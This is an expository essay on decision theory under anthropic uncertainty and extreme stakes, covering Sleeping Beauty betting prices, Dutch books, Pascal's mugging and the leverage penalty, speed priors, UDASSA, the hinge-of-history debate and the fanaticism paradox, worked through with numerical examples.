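U′(a, s) = U(a, s) / c(s)

Here a is an act, and Z is the sum of P(s) × c(s) over all states, which makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The c(s) cancel in every product, so

EU′(a) = EU(a) / Z

and both agents rank their options in the same order. (This assumes that the act doesn't change the probabilities of the states, and that Z is finite.)

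Take the walker with the umbrella, who gave rain a probability of 1/4. A second walker thinks rain is as likely as not, which doubles the probability of rain and multiplies that of a dry day by 2/3. If we divide the first walker's utilities by the same factors, we get:

| | Rain | Dry | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First walker's probabilities** | 1/4 | 3/4 | |
| Take the umbrella | 5 | 8 | 7.25 |
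| Leave it at home | 0 | 10 | 7.5 |
| **Second walker's probabilities** | 1/2 | 1/2 | |
| Take the umbrella | 2.5 | 12 | 7.25 |
| Leave it at home | 0 | 15 | 7.5 |

Both leave the umbrella at home. When they see dark clouds, which triple the odds of rain, the first walker's probability rises to 1/2 and the second's to 3/4. Taking the umbrella now has an expected utility of 6.5 for the first walker and 4.875 for the second, while leaving it has 5 and 3.75. The second walker's utilities are three quarters of the first's, so both take the umbrella.

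A utility function is *state-dependent* if the value of a prize varies with the state of the world. This is often reasonable, since a hundred dollars is worth more to someone whose house has just burnt down. But state-dependence makes probabilities hard to infer from preferences. The best-known method, Leonard Savage's, avoids the problem by assuming that prizes have the same value in every state.

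Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane argued in *State-Dependent Utilities* (1990) that this assumption doesn't settle the matter, because the same preferences imply different probabilities depending on which kind of prize has constant value. Their example of dollars and yen also works with only two states. Suppose a dollar buys 100 yen in state A and 200 in state B, and an agent is equally happy with a ticket that pays $1 in A or one that pays $1 in B. If dollars have constant value, the agent must think the states equally likely. But the tickets are also worth 100 yen in A and 200 yen in B, so if yen have constant value, the agent must think A twice as likely as B, which gives A a probability of 2/3.

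### A promise to N people

A stranger asks for five dollars, which an agent values at a thousandth of a life, and promises to save N lives. One agent values every life equally but divides the probability of the promise by N, as the leverage penalty requires. Another gives the promise the same probability whatever N is but has a bounded utility function, which never values the lives saved at more than one life. If both start from a probability of one in a billion, they calculate

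penalty: (10^-9 / N) × N = 10^-9

cap: 10^-9 × 1 = 10^-9

Both refuse, however many people the stranger mentions. Even with a higher cap of 1,000 lives, the promise would be worth 10^-6, well short of 10^-3.

We might tell the two agents apart by asking what each would pay for a ticket that pays a dollar if the stranger is telling the truth. The first would pay a billionth of a dollar divided by N, and the second a billionth of a dollar. But these prices reveal the agents' probabilities only if a dollar is worth the same to them whether or not the stranger is honest, which is the assumption that Schervish and his colleagues questioned.

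Strong evidence could also separate them. Suppose N is 10^30 and the stranger does something that multiplies the odds that his story is true by a trillion. The agent with the cap now believes him, but would give up no more than one life's worth of money. The other agent still thinks he is almost certainly lying, with odds of 10^27 to 1 against him, but it now values the promise at 1,000 lives.

### Three prices for Sleeping Beauty's ticket

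In Adam Elga's Sleeping Beauty problem, experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. They wake her on Monday however it lands. If it lands tails, they then erase her memory of Monday and wake her again on Tuesday. She knows all this, but when she wakes she can't tell which day it is. *Halfers* say that she should still give heads a probability of 1/2, which is also the answer under the self-sampling assumption (SSA) here. *Thirders* say 1/3, because only one of the three possible wakings follows heads, and the self-indication assumption (SIA) leads to the same answer.

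Each time she wakes, the experimenters offer her a ticket that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. What is the most she should pay? Suppose the price is x. On Sunday, she can work out that she will buy one losing ticket on heads and two winning tickets on tails. The expected profit is

½ × 2(1 − x) − ½ × x = 1 − 3x/2

which is zero when x is 2/3. If she counts only one ticket on tails, the expected profit is

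½ × (1 − x) − ½ × x = ½ − x

and the fair price is 1/2.

The third price comes from a thirder who reasons evidentially. She gives tails a probability of 2/3. She also treats buying this ticket as a sign that she buys one at the other waking too, so she counts two tickets on tails:

2/3 × 2(1 − x) − 1/3 × x = 4/3 − 5x/3

This is zero when x is 4/5, so she would pay 75p. But if she does this in a thousand experiments, 500 of them with heads, she will lose £375 on heads and win only £250 on tails. She has counted the second waking twice, once in the probability of tails and again in the payoff.

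| Probability of tails | Causal reasoning | Evidential reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 2/3 | 2/3 | 4/5 |

The causal reasoner ignores the other ticket, because buying this one doesn't cause her to buy that one. If she is also a halfer, she never counts the extra waking and turns down tickets at 60p, although buying them would earn her an average of 10p per experiment. The causal thirder and the evidential halfer each count it once, the thirder in the probability and the halfer in the payoff, so they pay the same price. Here, too, moving a factor of 2 between the probability and the payoff doesn't change the choice. *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2011) concludes that we can't infer Beauty's probabilities or her decision theory from what she does.

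### Which beliefs go with which decision theory?

R. A. Briggs argued in 2010 that causal decision theorists should be thirders and evidential decision theorists should be halfers. The argument uses *Dutch books*, sets of bets that an agent accepts one at a time but that together guarantee a loss.

Christopher Hitchcock had already devised a Dutch book against halfers. On Sunday, Beauty accepts a bet that pays 15 on tails and costs 15 on heads. At each waking, a bookie offers her a bet that pays 10 on heads and costs 10 on tails. (Each bet includes a tiny bonus so that she strictly prefers to take it.) A causal halfer accepts the waking bets. Ignoring the bonuses, she loses 15 and wins 10 on heads, and wins 15 and loses 20 on tails, so she loses 5 overall either way. An evidential halfer refuses the waking bet because she realises that accepting would cost her 20 on tails.

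Briggs found a matching set of bets against evidential thirders. The Sunday bet pays 15 on heads and costs 15 on tails. The waking bet costs 20 on heads and pays 5 at each of the two wakings on tails. The evidential thirder values the waking bet at 1/3 × −20 + 2/3 × 10 = 0, so with the bonus she accepts it, and she loses 5 overall whichever way the coin lands. Briggs proved that the other two combinations are safe from Dutch books under some reasonable assumptions, including that Beauty bets the same way at every waking she can't tell apart.

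The pairing has limits. *A Dutch book against sleeping beauties who are evidential decision theorists* (Conitzer, 2015) describes a variant in which evidential reasoners lose whether they are halfers or thirders. The Dutch book works only if Beauty also treats her choice as evidence of what she would do in situations where her information is different but "symmetric". *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* argues that a halfer who is vulnerable to a Dutch book needn't be irrational.

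*Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) shows that when the winnings from each waking add up, causal thirders always maximise their overall expected payout, while causal halfers sometimes don't. (*De se* beliefs are beliefs about one's own place in the world.) But the paper starts from a more complex game designed by Shaw, who argues that the thirder chooses wrongly and the halfer rightly under either decision theory.

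More complex games raise a coordination problem. Suppose Beauty is certain to wake twice, and wins £10 if she presses a green button both times, £1 if she presses a red one both times and nothing if she mixes them. If she expects to press red at the other waking, causal reasoning tells her to press red now, so she wins only £1. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) formalises this for games in which a player forgets earlier moves. A strategy is stable for a causal thirder exactly when it satisfies the standard first-order conditions for maximising expected utility. The best strategy always satisfies these conditions, but worse ones can too.

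### Deciding without anthropic probabilities

Armstrong's *anthropic decision theory* avoids the dispute between halfers and thirders by using only what they agree on: the coin's probability is 1/2, Beauty has a known utility function, and she will make the same decision at both wakings. On Sunday, she chooses the policy she wants her later selves to follow. Armstrong assumes that she can commit them to it if they remember the commitment and share her preferences.

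In the Incubator thought experiment, nobody exists beforehand to make a commitment, so he adds the principle that a problem's history doesn't matter. If two problems have the same agents, choices, probabilities and consequences, the decision should be the same in both.

The price then depends on what she values. If she wants to maximise the total winnings from all her wakings, she will pay up to 2/3, as before. If she wants to maximise the average per waking, tails is worth 1 − x instead of 2(1 − x), so she will pay only up to 1/2.

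Selfishness turns out to be ambiguous. Armstrong imagines two otherwise identical women, Sleeping Beauty and Snow White. Heads creates only one of them, with equal chances for each, while tails creates both. If Beauty gives no weight to a world in which only Snow White exists, her expected profit is

½ × (1 − x) − ¼ × x

and she will pay up to 2/3. If she cares about whichever woman exists on heads, the last term becomes ½ × x and her price is 1/2. In both versions she ignores Snow White's winnings on tails. Armstrong thinks this shows that selfishness isn't a stable concept.

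The reference-class problem reappears as a question about whom she cares about. Suppose she wants to maximise average winnings across a population that includes k people outside the experiment. Her highest price is then

2(1 + k) / (4 + 3k)

This is 1/2 with no outsiders, 0.57 with one and 0.65 with ten, and it approaches 2/3 as the population grows. Under SSA, widening the reference class affects probabilities similarly.

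For agents who aren't identical, Armstrong uses "self-confirming linkings", which are beliefs about how two agents' decisions are connected. These beliefs come true if both agents hold them. An agent who follows his theory adopts such a belief with anyone who would do the same, then maximises expected utility using the ordinary probabilities. He doesn't claim this is the ideal theory for non-identical agents, partly because they may have to negotiate over who gets most of the benefit.

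The theory gives two answers to the presumptuous philosopher problem. Suppose the crowded universe contains a trillion such philosophers for every one in the sparse universe. A selfish philosopher (in the second of the two senses) should bet at even odds, because he collects only his own winnings. One who cares about everybody's total winnings should accept odds of a trillion to one, because a trillion philosophers win if the crowded theory is true. The anomaly now comes from the utility function rather than the prior. Armstrong says that accepting such odds is no more counterintuitive than maximising expected utility when utilities are large and probabilities very small. But many people find that counterintuitive in Pascal's mugging, so the comparison isn't very reassuring.

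The Doomsday argument is a similar case. Suppose event X has a probability of 1/2 and would raise the total number of humans from 200 billion to 200 trillion. Event Y is independent of X and also has a probability of 1/2. Someone who wants to maximise average welfare values a ticket that pays £1 if Y happens about 500 times as highly as one that pays £1 if X happens, because £1 raises the average more in a small population. She bets as if humanity were almost certain to end early, although she gives that a probability of only 1/2.

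### What could separate the two faults?

One way to tell is to see whether the agent can learn from evidence. If the second walker records the weather for years and finds that it rains on a quarter of days, her probability of rain will fall to 1/4, but her utilities will stay the same. On a cloudy morning she will then put the chance of rain at 1/2, leave the umbrella at home and get wet more often than the first walker, who takes it. To keep matching the first walker's choices, she would have to revise her utilities every time she revised her forecast.

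This works less well when the agent can't get the relevant evidence. The dogmatic agent never learns what the right lever does, because its prior stops it from pulling that lever. And in Sleeping Beauty even a complete record isn't enough. Half of the experiments have tails, but two thirds of the wakings do. We could score her forecasts by their squared error, so that if she gives tails a probability of t, each waking costs her (1 − t)² on tails and t² on heads. Depending on whether we add up the errors from both wakings or average them, the expected error is

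total: ½ × 2(1 − t)² + ½ × t², lowest at t = 2/3

average: ½ × (1 − t)² + ½ × t², lowest at t = 1/2

Briggs thinks causal decision theorists should minimise the total and evidential ones the average, which gives the same pairing as the bets.

Another way to tell them apart is to change the utility function and see whether the anomaly persists. Bounding utility protects an agent from muggers but makes no difference to Adam or to the government in UN++, which suggests that the mugging depends on the utility function in a way that their cases don't.

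However, the algebra shows that a suitable change of utilities can hide almost any fault in a prior. If Adam multiplied all his utilities in the populous world by a billion, he would rate expulsion from Eden at −10^12 and go hunting, just as he would on the ordinary odds, but he would still confidently expect a deer. So the test is informative only if there is a reason for the new utility function besides removing the anomaly.

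The best test is probably whether the anomaly remains when the odds are known. Suppose that for five dollars you can use a machine that everyone agrees has a 10^-20 chance of saving 10^30 lives. The expected number of lives saved is 10 billion, so an agent that values every life equally will pay. Changing its prior wouldn't help, because nobody disputes the odds. Nor would it help in the St Petersburg game, where the coin is known to be fair and the expected winnings are still infinite. By contrast, if Adam acted on the known 1-in-10,000 chance of a deer, he would go hunting, and a dogmatic agent that knew what both levers paid would pull the better one. The machine example doesn't prove that the universal prior should give a mugger's story so much weight, since an agent can have both a bad prior and a bad rule.

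The test is harder to apply when people disagree about whether known odds should settle what an agent believes. Under SSA, Quantum Joe is almost certain of a zero, although he knows it has only a 10% chance. Beauty knows the coin is fair, but thirders still think she should give tails a probability of 2/3.

Her price of 4/5 also shows that a fault may not belong to the prior or the rule alone. The price falls to 2/3 if she lowers her probability of tails to 1/2 and keeps reasoning evidentially. It also falls to 2/3 if she keeps her probability of tails at 2/3 and switches to causal reasoning.

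### Do probabilities matter apart from choices?

The difference between two priors can matter even if the agents who hold them would always act alike, because we also use probabilities to predict and explain things. A physicist may want to know how many observers the universe contains even if she has no use for the answer, and it would be odd to tell her that the answer depends on how much she cares about them. Armstrong comes close to denying that such a difference matters when he argues that probability is the wrong tool for anthropic problems.

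Some arguments about Beauty's beliefs don't involve bets. Briggs discusses an example from Michael Titelbaum in which a friend rolls a die and leaves coloured paper by Beauty's bed. If the roll is odd, the paper is red on Monday and blue on Tuesday; if it is even, the colours are swapped. Suppose she wakes and sees red. This rules out heads with an even roll, because she would then have woken only once and seen blue. The other three combinations of coin and die were equally likely, so if she updates only on facts about the world, heads now has a probability of 1/3. Seeing blue would have had the same effect, so a halfer who updates this way changes her mind about the coin whichever colour she sees, although the colour seems irrelevant. A thirder gives heads 1/3 both before and after she sees the paper.

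Ackermans (2024), in *Sleeping Beauty*, reaches the thirder's answer by giving Beauty a lucid dream on each day. While she is dreaming, the four combinations of heads or tails with Monday or Tuesday are equally likely. If she then wakes, she can rule out heads on Tuesday, which leaves heads with a probability of 1/3. Ackermans (2026), in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, argues that halfers who follow David Lewis must, on their own principles, accept that the probability of heads drops below 1/2. They could reply that a Beauty who doesn't dream has no earlier belief to update in this way. Milano also defends the thirder's answer in *Bayesian Beauty*, using a standard Bayesian framework.

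Even without bets, though, belief and choice may not be entirely separable. Wolfgang Schwarz considers which probability Beauty should plan to have when she wakes. If the coin lands tails, she will follow the same plan on both days, and he suggests the right plan may depend on whether she evaluates it evidentially or causally. In that case, we would have to choose a decision theory before saying what she should believe about the coin.

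## Can a different prior remove the anomalies?

A mugger can exploit a universal prior because the number of lives he promises can grow much faster than the length of his story. Yudkowsky (2013) explains in *Pascal's Muggle* that a story of more than 332 bits is improbable enough to offset a promise to save 10^100 lives, but offsetting a promise to save a googolplex lives would take a story of more than 10^100 bits. One could instead make the prior depend on how many people the agent could affect.

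### A penalty on influence

The economist Robin Hanson suggested a reason to reduce the prior probability that one person can decide the fate of N people. If the fate of N people depends on a decision, very few people can be in a position to make it. Yudkowsky assumes that at most ten people share responsibility for an event and at most ten such events settle each person's fate, so a random agent has at most a 100/N chance of being responsible for the fate of N people. Yudkowsky calls the resulting reduction in prior probability, in proportion to 1/N, a *leverage penalty*.

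The factor of 100 makes little difference when N is enormous, so we can leave it out. If the mugger's story would have a weight of w without the penalty, the expected number of lives at stake is

w × 1/N × N = w

and N cancels. In the earlier illustration, the threat to 3↑↑↑↑3 people had a weight of about 10^-316 and the threat to 1,000 people had a weight of about 10^-304. With the penalty, these are also the expected numbers of deaths. Naming the larger number now makes the threat less effective, because the larger number takes 40 more bits to describe.

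The leverage penalty doesn't work without a complexity penalty. If the probability of saving N lives were exactly 1/N, five dollars would buy one life on average whatever number the mugger named, which is a bargain. Adding up the possibilities for every N would also give 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which is infinite. With both penalties, a program of n bits contributes

2^-n × 1/N × N = 2^-n

and these contributions add up to at most 1. De Blanc's theorem doesn't apply, because it requires a lower bound on each environment's probability that one can compute from the program alone. Here the probability also depends on N, and there is no general way to find N without running the program.

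A mugger could get around a prior that counts only people by threatening to torture one person for 3↑↑↑3 years. Yudkowsky's more general version counts causal nodes, the individual events in a network of causes and effects. A life that long contains a vast number of nodes, so very few of them can determine what happens to all the rest.

### Evidence that is never enough

The main objection to the leverage penalty is that evidence may never be able to overcome it. In Yudkowsky's dialogue, a man offers to save a googolplex lives for five dollars. The person he asks gives this a probability of one in a googolplex and refuses. A gap edged with blue fire then opens in the sky. The person now accepts that the man may have extraordinary powers, but remains certain that he won't save a googolplex lives. Yudkowsky calls such a person a Pascal's Muggle.

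The refusal follows from Bayes's rule. A person's eyes can supply 100 bits of evidence in a moment, which is enough to offset a prior of 2^-100, but offsetting a prior of one in a googolplex takes more than 10^100 bits. Yudkowsky thinks nothing a person could see in a century would favour one hypothesis over another by more than 10^(10^26) to 1, and he considers even that absurdly generous. The chance that the person's neurons have rearranged themselves to produce a false memory of the event is also much greater than one in a googolplex.

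The Muggle has the same trouble with science. A colleague discovers simple equations that explain dark energy and fit petabytes of telescope data exactly. The equations also imply that our descendants could use dark energy to create a googolplex people. Because anyone alive today might affect whether those people ever exist, the Muggle concludes that the equations must be wrong. The Muggle is rejecting a theory because it implies more observers, which is the same reason the presumptuous philosopher accepted one.

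### Paying a man you think is lying

Yudkowsky's first reply is that the penalty is easy to overcome in a universe the size of ours. Suppose the galaxies we can reach could support 10^80 centuries of life, and their future depends on the roughly 10^11 people who have lived on Earth so far. He puts the prior probability of being one of those people at about 10^-68, which 226 bits of evidence are enough to overcome. If only people on Earth have experiences like yours, you get that much evidence by looking around the room.

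Under the penalty, you can therefore think you are important, but only if your experiences are at least as rare as the influence you think you have. If 10^20 simulated people have your experiences for every real person who does, you probably have much less influence than you seem to. If there are a googolplex people, your experiences can't be rare enough, because far more people would hallucinate meeting the mugger than would really do so.

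His second reply is that the person can respond to evidence without believing the mugger. Suppose that the hole in the sky is a billion times more likely if the mugger is telling the truth. The probability of his claim rises from 1/N to 10^9/N, and the expected number of lives saved is

10^9/N × N = 10^9

so the person should pay. The decision depends on the strength of the evidence and not on the number the mugger chose. (This calculation leaves out the complexity penalty. If the story also has a weight of 10^-316, evidence of a billion to one is worth only about 10^-307 lives, and the person should still refuse.)

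Yudkowsky finds this reasoning "a bit suspicious". The person hands over five dollars while believing the money has only a 10^9/3↑↑↑3 chance of doing any good. Yudkowsky thinks that if he saw the sky open, he would instead conclude that his prior for the mugger's story had been too low, and would listen to what the mugger said about probability. He says an agent with good priors should almost never see 10^10 to 1 evidence for something it had given a probability of 10^-100. If it does, it should question both the evidence and the prior instead of settling on a probability of 10^-90.

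The mugger then asks him to imagine the hole in the sky, and argues that if seeing it would change his mind, he should already take the story more seriously. Yudkowsky disagrees, and admits that this is incoherent. His excuse is that a person with limited computing power can't work out everything their beliefs imply, so they may learn that they got the prior wrong, but only from a real surprise, not an imagined one.

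That seems fair for a person, but an ideal agent has unlimited computing power, so it doesn't have this excuse. If it thinks the leverage penalty might be a mistake, it has to include that possibility in its prior. Even a one-in-a-million chance that the penalty is wrong gives the mugger's story a weight of 10^-322 that isn't divided by N, so the agent should pay the mugger before seeing any evidence. As with the St Petersburg game, a small probability of the problem is enough to bring it back, so the penalty protects an agent only if the agent is certain that the penalty is right.

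### The cost in anthropic cases

Hanson's argument treats you as a random member of everyone who exists. This is the self-sampling assumption (SSA), so the argument has some of the same consequences. If Eve has a child, she and Adam will have decided the fate of two billion people, a position that only one person in a billion can be in. A leverage penalty therefore gives Eve the same reason the serpent gave her to think she won't conceive, and Adam can use it to conclude that his deer will appear. Yudkowsky worried that his proposal might imply something crazy about anthropic problems, and it does if we apply it to every decision that affects many people.

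The self-indication assumption (SIA) has the opposite effect. With its extra factor of N, the expected number of lives at stake becomes

w × N × 1/N × N = w × N

and the mugger again gains by naming a larger number. An agent can't use SIA to remove the Doomsday shift and still rely on the leverage penalty against muggers.

### How much should you trust a rough estimate?

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposes a different adjustment in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). He objects to donors who multiply several guesses together and treat the result as a charity's value. He compares this to preferring a restaurant with three reviews that average 5 stars to one with 200 reviews that average 4.75. The beer review site BeerAdvocate avoids this mistake by giving every beer ten extra reviews at the site's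 average, then 3.66. The same formula would give the two restaurants scores of 3.97 and 4.70.

For charities, Karnofsky assumes that the true values of possible actions follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and that the errors in estimates do too. Bayes's rule then gives a weighted average of the prior's mean and the estimate, in which each one's weight is 1 divided by its variance (the square of its typical spread). Let the prior have a mean of 0 and a spread of 1. If somebody estimates that an action is worth X, and the estimate is so rough that its error has a spread of X, the adjusted value is

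(1 × 0 + 1/X² × X) / (1 + 1/X²) = X / (1 + X²)

| Claimed value | Adjusted value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.099 |
| 100 | 0.01 |

Once a claimed value exceeds 1, the adjusted value falls as the claim grows. This agrees with Karnofsky's intuition that a threat to harm one person deserves more attention than a threat to harm 100. It also explains why he distrusts donors who say that an estimate would justify action even if the estimate were 99.99% likely to be worthless. If the estimate is a million, these donors value the action at 100, which is 0.01% of the estimate, while the formula gives about a millionth.

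The result depends on the error growing with the claim. If the error always had a spread of 10, the adjusted value would be X/101, and a mugger could make it as large as he liked.

It also depends on the normal distribution's thin tails, meaning that probability falls extremely fast at extreme values. The prior gives an action only about a 10^-2174 chance of being worth 100 or more. An estimate of X with an error as large as X barely changes this, because it makes a value of X less than twice as likely relative to a value of 0. But if the chance of an action being worth at least X fell only as 1/√X, values around 10,000 would have a probability of about 1/100 and add something like 100 to the expected value. If the mugger claimed a million, values around a million would add something like 1,000. The universal prior has a much heavier tail than this, since it gives 3↑↑↑↑3 roughly the weight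 of a 50-bit program.

The philosopher Toby Ord made a similar objection in the comments. He agreed that people should adjust their estimates, but said that neither a normal nor a log-normal distribution (one in which the logarithm is normal) suits Pascal's mugging. Karnofsky replied that these distributions were more reasonable approximations than Ord thought, and that most of his own arguments didn't depend on them. His answer to the mugger does depend on them, though his advice about charities may not.

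Thin tails also create a version of the Muggle's problem. Suppose an instrument with an error of only 1 reports that an action is worth 100, and there is a one-in-a-million chance that it is broken and prints random numbers up to 1,000. The probability that it is broken and prints 100 is about 10^-9. Under the thin-tailed prior, the probability that a working instrument gives this reading is about 10^-1086. The agent will conclude that the instrument is broken, and will probably conclude the same about a second instrument that gives the same reading.

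Karnofsky doesn't think anyone can write down the right prior for charities, because it isn't clear whether to compare a deworming charity with other deworming charities, health charities or all charities, which is another reference-class problem. A commenter, David Barry, started with an estimate of $100 per life saved and assumed that it came from the best 5% of charities. If 95% of charities fall within a 10,000-fold range of cost-effectiveness, a typical one saves a life for about $4,500. If they fall within a tenfold range, the figure is about $260. Karnofsky relies on intuition for most of these adjustments, which may work for a careful donor but doesn't provide a prior for an ideal agent.

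### Penalising slow programs

Yudkowsky had considered penalising programs that need a lot of time or memory in *Pascal's Mugging*. Jürgen Schmidhuber had proposed a prior of this kind, the *speed prior*, in 2002. Daniel Filan, Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter studied a variant in 2016 that gives a weight of 2^(-n)/t to a program of n bits that takes t steps to produce the data. They proved that this variant can predict data well if a program can estimate the true probabilities reasonably quickly.

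A program that simulates N people one after another must run for at least N steps. The speed prior therefore gives it a weight of at most 2^-n/N, and N cancels in the expected utility, as it does with the leverage penalty. The speed prior also reduces the influence of simulators who might steer a universal prior, because their program is slow.

This works only if every unit of utility takes some minimum amount of computation. A program can write a number with t digits in about t steps. If an agent wants to see the largest possible number on a screen, a program can produce about 10^t units of utility while its prior weight is penalized by a factor of only 1/t, and the expected utility can still be infinite. The speed prior doesn't help the dogmatic agent either, because a hell in which the reward is always 0 takes almost no time to compute.

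Yudkowsky called a penalty on time and space a "hack" and doubted that it was true. He asked whether we should believe that the galaxies are lights on a painted backdrop because a backdrop takes less computation, or that the universe is a rough simulation of one person's mind. Suppose, for illustration, that computing the real universe takes 10^120 steps and computing the backdrop takes 10^30. The speed prior then favours the backdrop by a factor of 10^90. The real universe becomes more probable only if the backdrop's program is more than about 300 bits longer, perhaps because it has to specify what every telescope will show. An agent that believed in the backdrop would also have little reason to help people far away, since the program might not simulate them in any detail.

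### Weighting observers by their addresses

Yudkowsky also asked what reality would have to be like for his combined penalty to be correct. He imagined that every computable universe exists and has an amount of "realness" that depends on the length of its program, and that this realness is divided equally among the universe's causal nodes. He called it "magical reality fluid" so that nobody, including himself, would mistake the idea for a solution.

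UDASSA ("universal distribution plus absolute self-selection assumption") is a similar proposal in which the shares are unequal. It weights each observer, or each moment of an observer's experience, by the length of the programs that output it. If a program uses n bits to describe a world and m bits to give the observer's address in it, the observer gets a weight of 2^-(n+m). In a world with N observers, a typical address takes about log₂ N bits, so a typical observer's weight is about 2^-n/N.

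The weights of all observers in all worlds add up to at most 1, which avoids the infinite total that makes SIA fail under a universal prior. The crank's claim that every planet has 10^(10^100) copies also gains no advantage, because the longer address needed to specify each copy offsets the number of copies. The Doomsday shift becomes much smaller too, because specifying the 60-billionth human takes about 36 bits and a little overhead, however many people are born later.

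But some observers in a large world have short addresses. "The person whose decision affects the most people" might take only 50 bits to specify, even in a world with 3↑↑↑3 inhabitants. If the mugger is talking to that person, the person's weight is 2^-(n+50), and N no longer cancels.

We can close this gap by also using the weights to decide how much each person matters. The people in the mugger's world then count for at most 2^-n together, so saving them all has a limited value. However, this changes the utility function as well as the prior. Someone whose address is ten bits longer than yours would matter only about a thousandth as much as you, and the choice of universal machine would partly determine who has a short address. Few people who care about others would accept this. Simulators with short addresses would also keep the advantage they had under the universal prior.

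### Is this the most influential time in history?

A dispute between Ord and another philosopher, William MacAskill, shows how a prior against influence works with more realistic numbers. In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, MacAskill (2019) asks whether people today can do more for the long-term future than people at any other time. He measures influence by how much good someone can expect to do by spending a given amount of resources directly rather than investing them. If people in the future will have more influence, donors may do better to invest their money and leave it for them to spend. At a 5% annual return, it would grow about 17,000-fold in 200 years.

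*Are we living at the hinge of history?* (MacAskill 2020) takes its prior from SSA. If n people will ever live, your prior probability of being among the m most influential is m/n. If humanity settles even a small part of the galaxy, there may be a trillion trillion people to come, so the prior probability of being among the million most influential is 10^-18. With only a hundred trillion people, it is still 10^-8.

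To raise the probability from 10^-8 to 1 in 10, we would need evidence that is about 10 million times more likely if we are that influential than if we aren't. A well-run trial with a p-value of 0.05, a common threshold for statistical significance, gives a factor of about 3. MacAskill doesn't see how informal arguments about the dangers of new technology could give a factor of 10 million. He also finds the claim that we are so influential "fishy". He thinks it probably comes from a mistake in our reasoning, just as a pack of cards that comes out in perfect order after a shuffle probably wasn't shuffled properly.

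In the comments on MacAskill's post, Ord says that the conclusion depends mostly on the prior, and that the prior is the wrong one. An event such as human extinction or the permanent lock-in of one set of values prevents any later event of that kind, so the probability that the first one happens in a given century should fall as we look further ahead. By Laplace's rule, if something hasn't happened in n centuries, the chance that it happens in the next one is 1/(n + 2). *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries, which gives a chance of about 1 in 2,000.

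Ord thinks we should count lives instead of years. About a twentieth of all the people who have ever lived are alive now, so he puts the chance of a decisive event in the next century at about 5%. Another standard prior, the Jeffreys prior, gives 2.5%. These figures are thousands of times higher than the 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a million that MacAskill suggested in his post.

MacAskill replies that Ord's rule gives the wrong answers to similar questions. The first person ever to live would have to give a probability of 1/2 to being the strongest person ever, even if she knew that billions would follow. The probabilities don't add up either. If there will be exactly three people, the chances that each is the most influential are

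1/2 + 1/2 × 1/3 + 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 3/4

although one of them must be. Ord answers that he wouldn't use the rule for strength or for a known total population. He uses it for events that rule out later ones. He also complains that MacAskill's prior implies that there is almost no chance of extinction in the next century, which reminds him of the presumptuous philosopher. In the end, he puts most weight on a weaker claim, that the prior should decline with time. He concedes that if we don't know how fast it declines, neither his conclusion nor MacAskill's follows from the prior alone.

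Another commenter suggested testing the priors against the past. Under MacAskill's kind of prior, it would have been very unlikely that life would first reach the Moon during humanity's first million years. Under Ord's, it would have been unlikely to take so long. The test counts against MacAskill's kind of prior but gives little support to Ord's.

MacAskill's very low prior also matters less once we consider what we already know. We are among the first 10^11 or so people, and nobody disputes this. Suppose we think there is a 10% chance that the million most influential people all live this early. The probability of being one of them is then at least

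0.1 × 10^6 / 10^11 = 10^-6

even if a trillion trillion people are still to come. This is a trillion times higher than 10^-18. It is essentially Yudkowsky's point about looking around the room. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how likely it is that early people have unusual influence, and MacAskill agrees that considerations of this kind can swamp his choice of prior. Mogensen (2022), in *The Hinge of History Hypothesis*, also criticises his arguments and finds unresolved ambiguities in his definition of influence.

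In his post, after considering the evidence, MacAskill put the chance that this is the most influential time at between 0.1% and 1%, although he said the estimate felt "very made-up". Unlike the mugger's victim, he may not need a more exact figure, because he thinks it plausible that even a 0.1% chance would justify spending significant resources on whatever would be best if it were true.

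## Can a different decision rule or utility function remove them?

An agent that keeps its universal prior might still refuse the mugger if it had a different utility function or decision rule. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows that every such change has unwelcome consequences. Suppose you are on your deathbed with a ticket from God for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with a probability of 0.999², and so on. Each trade looks too good to refuse. You die that night after 50,000 trades, holding a ticket for 10^50,000 years that had less than one chance in 10^21 of working.

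A steeper version gets there sooner. If each trade multiplies the prize by ten and cuts its probability by 1%, the ticket changes like this:

| Trades made | Years of happy life | Chance of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99% |
| 69 | 10^69 | 50% |
| 230 | 10^230 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 10^1,000 | 0.004% |

If you would take every trade, however long the chain, you accept *fanaticism*, the view that any sure good is worse than some tiny chance of a large enough good. Beckstead and Thomas call this recklessness. If you would refuse one of the trades because no increase in the devil's prize could make up for even a slight drop in its probability, they call you *timid*. You can also deny *transitivity*, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Each ticket can then be better than the one before without the last being better than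 the first.

The argument doesn't use expected utility, so an agent that adopts another rule still faces this choice. The same argument works for threats, with years of suffering in place of years of happiness.

### The Lifespan Dilemma

Yudkowsky's Lifespan Dilemma, which he based on an argument by Wei Dai, is a longer chain of the same kind. You have an 80% chance of living for 10^(10^10) years and will otherwise die within an hour. For a penny, a being called Omega offers to increase the number of years to 10^(10^(10^10)) and multiply your chance by 0.999999, which leaves you with 79.99992%. Further trades are free. After about 2.3 billion of them, you have one chance in 10^1000 of living for 10↑↑2,302,360,800 years. Omega then offers to restore your original 80% chance for another penny.

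Anyone who accepts has paid two pennies to end up where they started, and Omega can begin again. This is the usual objection to giving up transitivity. Beckstead and Thomas don't favour giving it up either, but they think readers could reasonably take the idea more seriously because their paper raises new problems for fanaticism and timidity but none for giving up transitivity.

Valuing each extra year less than the one before doesn't help. Suppose your utility is the logarithm of your lifespan. Omega's first trade still raises your utility from 10 billion to 10^(10^10). As long as utility has no upper limit, Omega can always name a lifespan long enough to make the next trade worthwhile. Yudkowsky thought some similar puzzles had obvious answers but admitted this one confused him.

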